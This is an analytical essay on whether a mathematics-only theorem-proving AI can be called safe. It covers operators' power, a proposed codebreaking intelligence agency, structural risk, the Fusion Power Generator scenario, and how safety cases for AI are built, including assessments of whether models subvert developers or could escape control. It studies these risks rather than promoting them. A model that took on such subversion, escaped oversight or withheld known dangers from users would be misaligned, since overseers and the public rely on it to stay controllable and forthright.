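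Bostrom mentioned a mathematical oracle that would accept only formal questions and might instantly solve almost anything the whole profession could solve in a century. But he presented it as a stepping stone to more general systems, and his remarks about the operator's power are about oracles that can answer any kind of question. A would-be dictator could use such an oracle to find out which generals to bribe, but could not use a mathematics-only AI for this. The operator's power is therefore narrower in the mathematical case, perhaps much narrower.

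A prover that knows only mathematics also allows fewer safeguards. Bostrom wondered whether to build an oracle that declines to answer when it predicts that the answer would have catastrophic consequences, and Naff's AI would have to recognise a genocidal command. The prover can't predict such consequences or recognise such a command, because it knows nothing about the world outside mathematics.

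*Thinking inside the box*, Bostrom's paper with Armstrong and Sandberg, describes the danger of a machine powerful enough to shape the future around its own goals, which might be flawed. The argument about operators assumes a machine with the same power but attributes the flawed goals to the people who use it. If the paper's methods worked perfectly, the oracle would have no goals of its own to impose, and the future would depend on the goals of whoever asked it questions.

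Bostrom was once less worried about this. In *Re: Passive AI*, an early post to a mailing list, he allowed that an unwise person might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but supposed that the same person would otherwise build an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly. This is a good reply if the person could build such an AI. It doesn't cover an official who demands access to someone else's prover, or a thief who steals it, since neither could have built anything comparable.

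*AI-Enabled Coups* also needs some adapting before it applies to a prover. In two of its three main mechanisms, AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants. These systems either obey a single leader or have a hidden loyalty to someone such as the head of the company that built them. Neither mechanism has much to do with a prover, which can't do the work of a soldier or a civil servant.

The remaining mechanism, exclusive access, is more relevant. A few people might get sole use of AI systems that surpass top experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A mathematics-only AI could help with some hacking, and perhaps with the parts of weapons development that engineers can state formally. The report's coup scenarios mostly combine several of these abilities, so they are weak evidence about what a prover could do alone. In one, a president uses superior hacking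 to take control of military robots and then dissolves the legislature. A prover could help with the hacking if the robots recognised their orders by digital signatures, but the coup would still depend on there being robots to control.

The account of how access narrows carries over best to mathematics-only AI. Davidson and colleagues point out that companies use new models internally for months before the public gets them, and may never release the most dangerous abilities. Ordinary employees may lose access as well. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use for the sake of productivity, or a head of state for national security, and employees would find it hard to stop either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the governance of systems that companies use internally, describes a hypothetical executive who shares privileged access to a next-generation system with a few trusted researchers.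 Without oversight, members of the group could begin using it to consolidate their own power. All of this applies as much to a system that proves theorems as to one that writes speeches, provided the theorems are valuable enough.

Davidson and colleagues write that people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on their leaders throughout history. A narrow system can remove such a check without replacing any soldiers, because a government with a good enough prover would need fewer human codebreakers, who can refuse or resign.

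An older book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), makes the general point without specifying a mechanism. It argues that AI is likelier to threaten humanity by enabling a small group of people to gain power over everyone else than by fighting humanity itself, as it does in films. Its main example is an army of robot soldiers, which could tempt even decent leaders to take over a government. A mathematics-only AI would not provide soldiers, but it might create a similar temptation. An operator who can read a rival's messages without being caught always has a reason to do so, and may be able to justify it as being in the public interest.

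### A private intelligence agency run on theorems

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a LessWrong post, describes how a well-meaning group might use a mathematical system to gain power. It starts from remarks by Yudkowsky, who thought it might be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent than to build other powerful AI safely. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a difficult statement about whole numbers. In that case, he said, there would be a plausible but uncertain way to save the world. He added that finding a real pivotal act that required only proofs would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research.

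The post proposes a three-part plan. The group would first use the system to make $100 billion or more, possibly from finance, materials science and nuclear energy, with finance expected to pay soonest. It would then set up a private or multinational intelligence agency to watch for dangerous AI research. Finally, it would persuade the researchers to stop and support international bans on their work.

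He gives the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA as $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. He also expects his agency to be more efficient, because it would have no entrenched bureaucracy, shifting priorities or political interference. It would also have the prover, and he writes that the "first and most obvious use" of the system is to attempt an attack on the most widely used forms of cryptography. The system might also find zero-day exploits, ways of breaking into software through flaws its makers don't know about.

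The last part is the vaguest, and he admits he spent much less time on it. He wants the group to become the recognised international authority on dangerous AI rather than enforce a ban unilaterally. It would keep a "decision structure that is de facto not very much influenced by any governments". Friendly enforcement agencies would then stop dangerous research, sometimes outside their own jurisdictions, and the group might reward them politically and technologically. Advanced chips might go only to heavily monitored cloud providers. He called an earlier version of the plan stupid, in the hope that others would improve it.

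The post illustrates every step of the argument. The prover does nothing wrong, since it gives correct theorems to the people who asked for them. Those people do not see themselves as criminals, because they want to prevent human extinction. Yet a private group would be reading other people's secrets and helping to decide what research the world may do. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists the group's motive, the belief that not seizing power would lead to a catastrophe. Governments may interfere with intelligence agencies for bad reasons, but courts and elected committees also interfere with them, and an agency free of political influence is free of those checks too.

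It would be unfair to call the plan a coup, because the author wants international organisations to take part and expects enforcement to rest on moral authority. But the codebreaking comes before that authority exists, and the agency would remain independent even if that authority were lost. If the group were wrong about which research was dangerous, it isn't clear who could overrule it.

One commenter objected on more practical grounds that the post contained two plans, one to make a lot of money and another to save the world with it. The commenter saw little reason to expect this community to find a way to make money with AI, since many clever people were already looking for one. The community would be more likely to get the money by convincing some governments or a very rich person such as Elon Musk. The author agreed, and added that this approach wouldn't require waiting for the AI. He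 still thought that a mathematical AI might yield strategic advantages beyond money, such as the exploits.

Another commenter warned that if the system earned $100 billion, many people would try to steal or copy it, and some might use up their own secret exploits to do so. The author replied that he would keep it offline in something like a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. He conceded that a state-level effort might succeed, which would make a government the system's new operator.

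The first doubt weakens the plan more than it weakens the argument. If the money comes from a billionaire, the prover mainly contributes by breaking codes and finding exploits, which are the parts of the plan that threaten other people. Arbital's *Oracle*, an encyclopedia-style entry, says more broadly that there is no apparent way to save the world with a machine that recognises provable statements, even if people could build one safely. That is a reason not to rely on theorems for a pivotal act, but it is a weaker reason not to worry about them, because serious harm is much easier to achieve than a lasting improvement in humanity's prospects. A codebreaking method, for example, could let one government spy on all its opponents without coming close to saving the world.

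Neither of these commenters asked who would restrain the agency, though others have asked this about pivotal acts in general. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that if humanity needs to change course, it may do better through many acts by many people and institutions than through a single act by one group. This takes more coordination but may involve less extreme risk-taking. In the comments on a copy of the essay, someone asked who would control the drones that enforced a worldwide ban, and whether the resulting dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. The same person observed that vague descriptions make such schemes sound less frightening, and "friendly enforcement agencies" is a good example of such a description.

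### Whether the argument condemns every powerful technology

Steel, printing and electricity also gave power to the people who controlled them, and some of those people were neither benign nor accountable. A more reliable rifle is no safer in a murderer's hands. If the argument shows that a mathematics-only AI is unsafe, it seems to show the same of most useful inventions, and a builder would then learn almost nothing from being told that a system is unsafe.

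Supporters of the argument can accept some of this. People sensibly ask who owns and inspects a uranium enrichment plant, even though its centrifuges have no goals. But they don't ask this about every steelworks, so the argument needs a way to distinguish a prover from a steelworks. The possible differences are that a prover's power might be exclusive, secret or fast.

Exclusive access matters because rivals with the same technology can restrain each other. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the AI abilities that help with a coup, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. They expect access to become more concentrated as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, and perhaps as governments merge the leading projects into one.

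*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues instead that the first operator's lead would be short, because competitors and eventually open models will catch up, as they have before. It also warns that wide access lets smaller groups carry out damaging attacks on important digital systems. But harm from many small groups is a different problem from one operator that nobody can resist, and is closer to the ordinary misuse that the governance view addresses. If the post is right about how fast abilities spread, the argument about operators' power is much weaker.

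Exclusive use of a theorem depends almost entirely on keeping it secret, whereas most technologies can remain exclusive even after people know how they work. A state that learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs a large industrial plant to make one, but a state that learns a fast way to factor numbers may need only a computer. An operator's lead can therefore vanish as soon as a rival learns the result or rediscovers it.

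Codebreaking is unusually easy to keep secret. Davidson and colleagues note that raising a substantial military force has always been slow and visible and has required many people. By contrast, reading an intercepted message with a computed key leaves no mark on it, so the victims keep using the broken code. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, many people believe that intelligence agencies are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. If they are right, a secret method would expose old messages as well as new ones. The essay also warns that a company that found public-key encryption to be broken might be sworn to secrecy, and the public might never find out.

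The operators who could keep such a secret may include people outside the companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience that August, "We want access to all the models". The agency had a legitimate reason to want access, since it was taking a key role in a voluntary government programme to test models. But it also breaks codes, and it becomes a second operator of any model it can query freely. The company then has less exclusive access to the model, but the results are hardly more public.

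Speed matters because people need time to respond. Most older inventions spread slowly enough for rivals to copy them and for legislatures to notice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a burst of new technology could concentrate power in several ways, and that some of the same inventions would help those who gained power to keep it. For example, a leader with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would depend on far fewer supporters. US officials have described a similar concern about rivalry between states. CyberScoop reported in September 2026 that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" and that a country that fell behind would find it much harder to catch up.

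These worries about speed apply only partly to mathematics. A prover could produce a dangerous result in a day, while the world has historically taken a decade or two to replace an encryption method, so an operator could hold an advantage for years. But a way to break an encryption method loses its value as people replace that method, and a theorem can't supply the loyal armies that would make the advantage permanent. A lead in mathematics therefore looks temporary, and an operator would have to convert it into some other kind of power before it expired. Some surveillance could also improve safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that it could help to catch terrorists or people plotting a coup.

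With these replies, the argument no longer applies to steel, and it applies to a prover only when the results are powerful and the operators have sole access to them, can hide them, and can act before anyone else responds. It might not apply to a prover whose operators had to publish everything, though publication has its own dangers. Laws could change all of these conditions, so supporters of the governance view may fairly say that the argument now supports their position. But the conditions also affect whether the laws work. For example, a rule that operators must report any code-break is hard to enforce if they can hide that they have one.

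## The view that some harms are neither misuse nor misalignment

Some writers think that dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment leaves something out, because correct mathematics could do harm that nobody wants even if the machine works perfectly. Such harm differs from deliberate misuse. A thief who uses a prover to rob a bank knows that he is doing wrong, and an official who uses one to spy on her opponents at least knows that she is spying.

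### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, began with the two categories most people then used for the risks, misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly when they had malicious aims. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. A misaligned AI would count as an accident. They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on a single person or machine that should have behaved differently. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how incentives affect the way people build and use it.

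Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway system before the First World War. On a prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so governments acting mostly in self-defence ended up in a huge war. If this is right, the railways contributed to the disaster while running as their designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

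A prover could have a similar effect. Suppose five governments each use one to test their own encryption, and all five find the same fast way to compute private keys. None of them wants a conflict, but each knows the method will become worthless when other countries change their encryption, and each suspects its rivals have found it too. The prudent choice for each government is to break into its rivals' networks now and find out. A rival that notices the break-in can't tell whether it is a precaution or the start of an attack. Scholars call this the "cybersecurity dilemma", and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI could make it worse by increasing the pressure to break in first and escalate quickly.

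The provers here have only returned correct proofs, and restraint by one government would barely reduce the risk. If each of the five governments has an independent 60% chance of breaking into a rival's network, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. If one government holds back entirely, the chance is still about 97%.

A government that told everyone about the weakness would do much more good than one that only held back, because everyone could then start changing their encryption. So individual choices still matter despite the incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported the weaknesses they found in 2026, even though they are competitors. This is encouraging, but it is easier for two American companies to report to their own government than for five rival states to confide in each other.

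Competition can also make operators careless before they find anything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018 although it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the system off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pressure on AI companies, which may lose customers to less cautious rivals if they delay a release for more testing. A company that reviewed every theorem before selling it would face the same problem.

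Later work has taken up parts of this view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a separate risk. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) write mainly about the tension between misalignment and misuse risks, but they add that the effects of AI depend on its social context. People have done less about structural risks than about misalignment and misuse. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists structural risks among four areas of risk but sets them aside because they "require bespoke approaches".

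Breaking into a rival's network is a deliberate act, so what the five governments did can be misuse and still have structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for this overlap by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. The governments may well deserve blame, but replacing their leaders with nicer people would not change their incentives. This makes the structural view more modest, because if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger is structural, though one can still ask how much changing the incentives would reduce it.

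### Harm without ill intent

One participant in the online discussion of theorem-proving AI described how questions about fundamental physics could lead to superweapons without any ill intent. People might only want to know how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, but the answers might also show how to convert matter directly into energy, or how to make anything radioactive decay all at once. The participant concluded that the answers to some questions are dangerous to know.

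*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (Wentworth, 2020) tells a more detailed story of the same kind. A man asks GPT-N, an imaginary successor to the language models of the time, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. He builds it, it works, and he shares the plans online, which soon gives the world cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have told him that it could, but had no reason to mention this unprompted. The plans are now everywhere, and sooner or later people will work out how to use them to make a thermonuclear warhead at home.

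GPT-N told no lies in this story. It gave the man a design that did what he wanted, and it would have truthfully answered a question about bombs. The man also meant no harm. He wanted to power his house and then share his good fortune. Each step looks reasonable to the person taking it, but together the steps make a catastrophe likely.

One of Wentworth's commenters called the scenario a case of misuse, or of a very dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, and not a case of misalignment. This is right about the final step, since someone with harmful intentions still has to build the bomb. But that person needs no access to GPT-N, because the plans are already public by then. The last good chance to prevent the disaster came earlier, when only an honest system and a well-meaning man were involved.

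*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) helps classify such cases by treating intent and competence as separate questions. When a thief factors a bank's key, a person intends the harm and the system is competent. When a self-driving car crashes because it misread the road, nobody intends the harm and the system is incompetent. With the fusion generator, nobody who uses the system intends any harm, but the system is extremely competent. The usual measures against misuse, such as vetting customers, would not have helped, because the man with the garage would have passed.

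He may still be partly to blame. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post pointed out that the law has several grades of fault between intent and accident: knowingly causing harm as a side effect, recklessly taking a known risk of harm, and negligently missing a risk one should have seen. The man was negligent if a sensible person would have thought of bombs; otherwise he was just unlucky. A company that sold GPT-N would have less of an excuse, because selling it without any precaution looks more like recklessness once the company knows that users will overlook such dangers.

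Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, thought the word "accident" hides harms of this kind. In the discussion of his post he wrote that "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also worried that the word leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Another researcher, Rob Bensinger, defended the dichotomy, arguing that it only separates outcomes the developers intended from outcomes they didn't. On that reading it covers every outcome, but it puts a machine with the wrong goals, a race between governments and an honest answer to an innocent question in the same category, although they need quite different remedies.

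### Who could have given a warning

Whether these cases count against alignment depends on what information the system has. The man in the garage did not want to give everyone a bomb, so an AI that was aligned with him in Christiano's sense and had information about the danger would surely have mentioned it. Wentworth's GPT-N does not mention it, so it is hard to call GPT-N aligned in this sense. One commenter thought it was aligned well enough with its user and concluded that alignment is not the same as safety. The conclusion is true, but the story is poor evidence for it because GPT-N did what the man asked without taking account of what he wanted.

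A different commenter described an AI that would do better, one that would help only if it believed the user both wanted something and understood what would follow. In the fusion case, it would keep talking to the user until he clearly understood the consequences for society and approved of them.

The physics example changes if the answers come from a mathematics-only AI, because such a system can't warn anyone, whatever its motives. It has only symbols and rules for combining them. It has no information that one symbol stands for energy, that the equations describe something people could build, or that people don't want to be blown up. The missing warning is a reason against restricting the AI to mathematics, not a sign of misalignment, just as Christiano's assistant wasn't misaligned when it bought the wrong fruit. Training the system to prove harder theorems wouldn't help, since it would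 find more dangerous results and still give no warnings.

The physicists could ask the prover about safety themselves, for example whether their equations allow a device of a certain size to release more than a certain amount of energy in a thousandth of a second. But they would have to think of the question and then translate it into formal language. Wentworth's user only had to type one sentence of English, and he didn't think to do it. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions, because powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for them to know what to ask. His conclusion applies even more to a prover than to GPT-N.

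He also concludes more broadly that the more complex the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs its own model of what humans want. This contradicts the advice of Kumar and Garrabrant, who thought an AI would be safer if it knew nothing about people. Both views have merit, because an AI needs to know about people to warn them but can use the same knowledge to manipulate them. The commenter who wanted an AI to check its users' understanding also listed manipulation among the dangers of a system that learns human values.

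Someone who fears a takeover by machines much more than an overlooked bomb could reasonably choose the prover and get the warnings elsewhere. Engineers or a separate general-purpose AI could review each theorem before publication. Filtering the questions beforehand is also possible but has its own difficulties. A reviewing AI, however, would have to know about the world and about people, so its owners would have to worry about its motives. The prover's ignorance would then no longer be enough to make the whole arrangement safe.

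### Whether the point is too obvious

One commenter told Wentworth that nothing is inherently safe. You wouldn't give a knife to a baby, for example. People who favour tool-like AI accept that tools can hurt people. They claim only that a tool would not work *against* its users, which removes one class of risk. Supporters of mathematics-only AI could say the same, and if they claim no more than that, the fusion generator example doesn't refute them.

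Wentworth replied with a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels when landing. The remedy was to put a small rubber wheel on one of the levers, because telling pilots to concentrate would not have worked every time. He argued that a designer who builds in a safeguard takes a chance once, whereas leaving safety to users means taking a chance every time they use the system.

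He is right if the risk stays constant. If each use of a system carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding one is about 37% over 1,000 uses and below 1% over 5,000. The commenter replied that people learn from accidents, so the risk need not stay constant. If it started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its current value with each use, the chance of ever having a disaster would stay below 10%, no matter how many times people used the system.

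This is a good answer for accidents that people can survive and study, such as plane crashes. It is weaker for information because, as Wentworth points out, sharing information is irreversible. One published design for an easily built bomb could be enough to cause serious harm, and learning to ask better questions afterward would not withdraw it.

### The distance from a theorem to a weapon

The most reassuring reply is that pure mathematics rarely hurts anyone by itself. In the physics example, a prover could work out what follows from a theory, but it couldn't discover whether the theory is true, because that takes experiments. Someone would then have to design a weapon, obtain the materials and pay for it. These steps take time, and other people may notice them.

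One of Wentworth's commenters made this point by citing a truck driver who, as a hobby, built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources. The commenter asked why such bombs aren't going off everywhere if a design is enough. Another reader answered that the truck driver had no uranium core, so he had built a model, not a weapon. The first commenter added that a fusion device would need huge banks of capacitors, and that charging them would attract the attention of governments that already watch for unusual electricity use. Wentworth avoids these obstacles only by stipulating that the generator in his story is cheap and simple.

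Nothing guarantees that dangerous ideas will be hard to carry out. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that it did. He asks what would have happened if it had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that case, Szilard could not have explained to other physicists why they should keep quiet without spreading the secret, and few would have listened without an explanation.

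The real history also shows that people may spend much of the extra time in a race of the kind that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Szilard saw the danger early and tried to persuade other physicists not to publish, and twelve years passed between his walk and the first atomic bombs. But after he and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, the government eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first, and they carried on after Germany's defeat.

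Code-breaking leaves defenders less time than nuclear weapons do, because it doesn't require uranium. OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they found were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so nobody had to build anything to make the systems vulnerable. An attacker would still have to write software, intercept messages and perhaps pay for a great deal of computing. Defenders can use that delay only if somebody recognises how the theorem could be used, and the prover can't provide that information. A seemingly harmless result about whole numbers could sit in a public archive for years before anyone saw its use, and the first person to do so could be an attacker.

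## What a safety case has to cover

Someone who calls a prover safe could mean that it will never act against anyone, or that it is acceptable to build one and let people use it. Supporters of the governance view mostly defend the first claim, while people who worry about operators mostly attack the second, so both sides could be right. Safety engineers deal with such ambiguity by writing down exactly what they claim and the conditions under which it holds.

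### How engineers argue that something is safe

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into the objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the safety case holds.

The top claim in a safety case for an office lift might be that the lift is acceptably safe for carrying up to eight people at a time over the next twenty years. An engineer breaks this into sub-claims, such as that the cable won't snap and that the doors won't open onto an empty shaft. Each sub-claim needs evidence, perhaps load tests for the cable and inspection records for the doors. The case covers only carrying up to eight people in an office block, so it doesn't show that the lift can safely carry a grand piano. Engineers often draw the argument as a flow chart in goal structuring notation, so that readers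 can see which claims support which.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that the designer first has to draw a boundary around the system, usually around whatever they control, and specify the conditions in which it has to be safe. If the boundary is too small, nobody addresses some of the risks the designer is responsible for. If it is too big, the designer has to answer for risks they can't control. A lift company shouldn't have to prove that nobody will start a fire on the fourth floor, but it should probably consider what the lift does if somebody does.

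*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites a complaint by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that safety cases often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Omissions are hard to spot because everything that does appear in a safety case may be correct. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern when he analysed the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would focus on possible failures.

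### Whether AI safety cases include misuse

Clymer and colleagues worked out how an AI developer could write a safety case. The developer describes the whole system it wants to deploy, including the people who help keep the AI safe, and lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or that companies allowed to modify the model will follow the terms of service. After that, it examines how the AI might behave, first in small parts of the system and then in the system as a whole. The developer aims to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

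"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" includes misuse in what a safety case must cover. It defines a catastrophe as one that could be caused by people misusing an AI, an AI acting autonomously, or both together. It sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference).

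The five-step case for a mathematics-only AI combines the first three of these. The prover lacks the knowledge to manipulate anyone, runs in a sealed box, and has no goals that would lead it to cause harm. These features limit the harm the prover could do on its own, but they are no evidence about what people will do with the proofs it supplies to anyone who asks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has worked on safety cases that cover misuse and on others that don't. It first planned to focus on loss of control and autonomy. Its later work, listed in *Safety Cases*, includes a sketch of a case for controlling AI and, from June 2025, an example of a case for safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes these safeguards as technical measures developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a system.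 AISI also suggests that a safety case could help engineers decide whether to train a model to refuse requests about how to steal money from a bank. Such training would help little with a prover, because the thief would be asking it a question about whole numbers.

Most of this work was about deployment, but *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which AISI also lists, anticipated that more capable systems would need safety cases for training decisions too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.) OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

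OpenAI's training safety guidelines do not cover misuse by customers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Within that scope, they are quite demanding. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says another team member must look for weaknesses in the safety documentation and write a dissent. Each senior leader who reviews it can veto the training run.

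A safety case for training a prover should cover misuse, even though a model in training has no customers. A prover learns by attempting proofs and getting rewards for those that the checker accepts, so it could find a dangerous theorem long before anyone sells access to the model. The guidelines also require tamper-proof records of what AI agents do during training. These records are useful for investigating a misbehaving model, but a prover's records would include a permanent copy of any dangerous theorem it found.

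OpenAI covers other risks in other documents. Its *frontier governance framework* applies to released models, and in some cases to models used internally, with respect to risks from circumventing oversight. An executive entitled to use an unreleased prover wouldn't have to circumvent anything to misuse it. Neither document may therefore cover misuse by the company itself, even if each is reasonable for its own purpose.

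Work on misuse generally assumes the developer is trustworthy. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers misuse by "non-state actors". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed industry standards to limit misuse by third parties. These approaches could deal with someone who steals a prover, but not with a company or government that runs its own, the kind of operator whose power worries people most.

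### Three ways for the argument to fail

Suppose a lift company argues that its cable can't snap and concludes that the lift is safe. If the doors open at the wrong moment and somebody falls down the shaft, the conclusion was false. If nobody falls but a reviewer notices that the company never tested the doors, the argument has a gap. The lift may be safe, but the company hasn't shown that it is. If the company says it only meant by "safe" that the cable wouldn't snap, its conclusion is true but narrower than its customers probably believed.

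People who say that code-breaking refutes the safety of mathematics-only AI could mean any of these things. Whether the fifth step of the safety case is false depends on who runs the prover and under what rules, which the informal version leaves out. A thief with a sealed prover is a counterexample to the claim that a prover is safe whoever runs it. But a dangerous theorem doesn't refute the narrower claim that a prover is safe with certain operators under certain rules. When researchers find a weakness, report it, and see it repaired in time, the rules may be working as intended.

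A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against the safety case than dual-use output is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the safety case is sound and 20% if it is badly mistaken. A catastrophe would then multiply the odds that the case was mistaken by 200. No mathematics-only AI has caused one, and the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 came from general-purpose models.

It is much easier to show that the argument has a *gap*. An inference is invalid if its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false, so one possible example is enough. The auditor and the thief who ask the same prover the same question are such an example. In both cases the prover has no knowledge of people, has no goals, passes its answer through a sound checker and seizes no power, but the thief's case ends in a robbery. The first four steps therefore can't rule out the robbery. This was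 also true before 2026, but that year's discoveries make the gap harder to dismiss as a technicality.

Clymer and colleagues ask developers to justify their assumptions about the setting. Supporters could reply that every informal argument leaves something unsaid, and that they were obviously assuming honest operators. They can assume this, but they still have to justify it, and examining the prover can't do that because the assumption is about people.

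Supporters could also say that they only ever meant the fourth step, that the machine won't seize power. If so, they made no mistake in reasoning, but their conclusion is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. This would still matter if a customer or a minister understood the word more broadly. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) similarly fears that AI companies in general will carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

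### The narrow case

Dual-use results do not refute one version of the safety case. This version stops at the fourth step of the original, which concludes that the system will not itself seize power because it is ignorant of people, has no goals and gives only checked answers. It assumes that the system receives only formal questions, runs in a sealed environment and releases only what a proof checker accepts.

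If this system broke a widely used encryption scheme, we would learn that it is good at number theory and that the scheme was weak, but not that the system wants anything.

The premises still need evidence, and even a claim this modest can take a lot of work to support. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced 60 pages on nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm.

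Some of the outside scrutiny of AI companies is similarly narrow. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. None of these claims is about what OpenAI's staff ask the models to do.

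According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. This doubt applies to the narrow case itself. A proof of 17 million lines is already more than anyone can read. But a system with no goals has no reason to escape, so the narrow case can still hold if there is good evidence that the system has none. The case shouldn't depend on people noticing something odd in the proofs.

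### The broad case and what it lacks

The broad case is an argument that building and running the system is acceptably safe, so it has to cover every route to a catastrophe. Let *t* be the chance that the system seizes power, *a* the chance that somebody deliberately uses its answers to cause a catastrophe, and *u* the chance that its answers lead to one that nobody intended. The total chance of a catastrophe is at most *t* + *a* + *u*. If the threshold is 0.1% and the developer shows in a narrow case that *t* is at most 0.01%, the developer still has to show that *a* + *u* is at most 0.09%.

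To estimate a with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that the prover finds a sufficiently dangerous result, then a 5% chance that the result reaches someone who would use it to cause a catastrophe, and then a 10% chance that nobody stops that person or repairs the weakness in time. Multiplying these gives 0.25%, which is too high. But good evidence on one point can make up for weaker evidence on another. If the operators could reduce the 5% to 1%, a would fall to 0.05%.

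The five-step case has no premises about who asks the questions, who sees the answers or what the answers can do. A repaired version would keep the first four steps and continue roughly like this:

5. Everyone who can question the system, including its owners, is accountable to somebody who can stop them.
6. Nobody else can get hold of the system or the means to build it.
7. Somebody recognises each dangerous answer before it reaches anyone who would exploit it.
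8. The people at risk can protect themselves before an answer does catastrophic damage.
9. Other people's provers don't make any of these claims false.
10. Therefore building and running the system is acceptably safe in the stated setting.

Evidence that the people asking questions are *accountable* could include identity checks, a log of every question, held by someone other than the operator, and the results of auditors' attempts to get forbidden questions through. A veto by senior staff is weaker evidence when the owners are the danger, because owners can replace staff. Outside auditors may also depend on the operator's cooperation. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information based on employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused. A change of ownership should reopen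 this part of the case because it changes who can ask questions.

To show that *nobody else* can get the system, a developer could hire teams to try to steal it. The teams should try to steal the methods used to build the prover as well as its weights. Westover points out that bad actors could steal a company's algorithmic innovations and use them harmfully even if the company never built a dangerous model.

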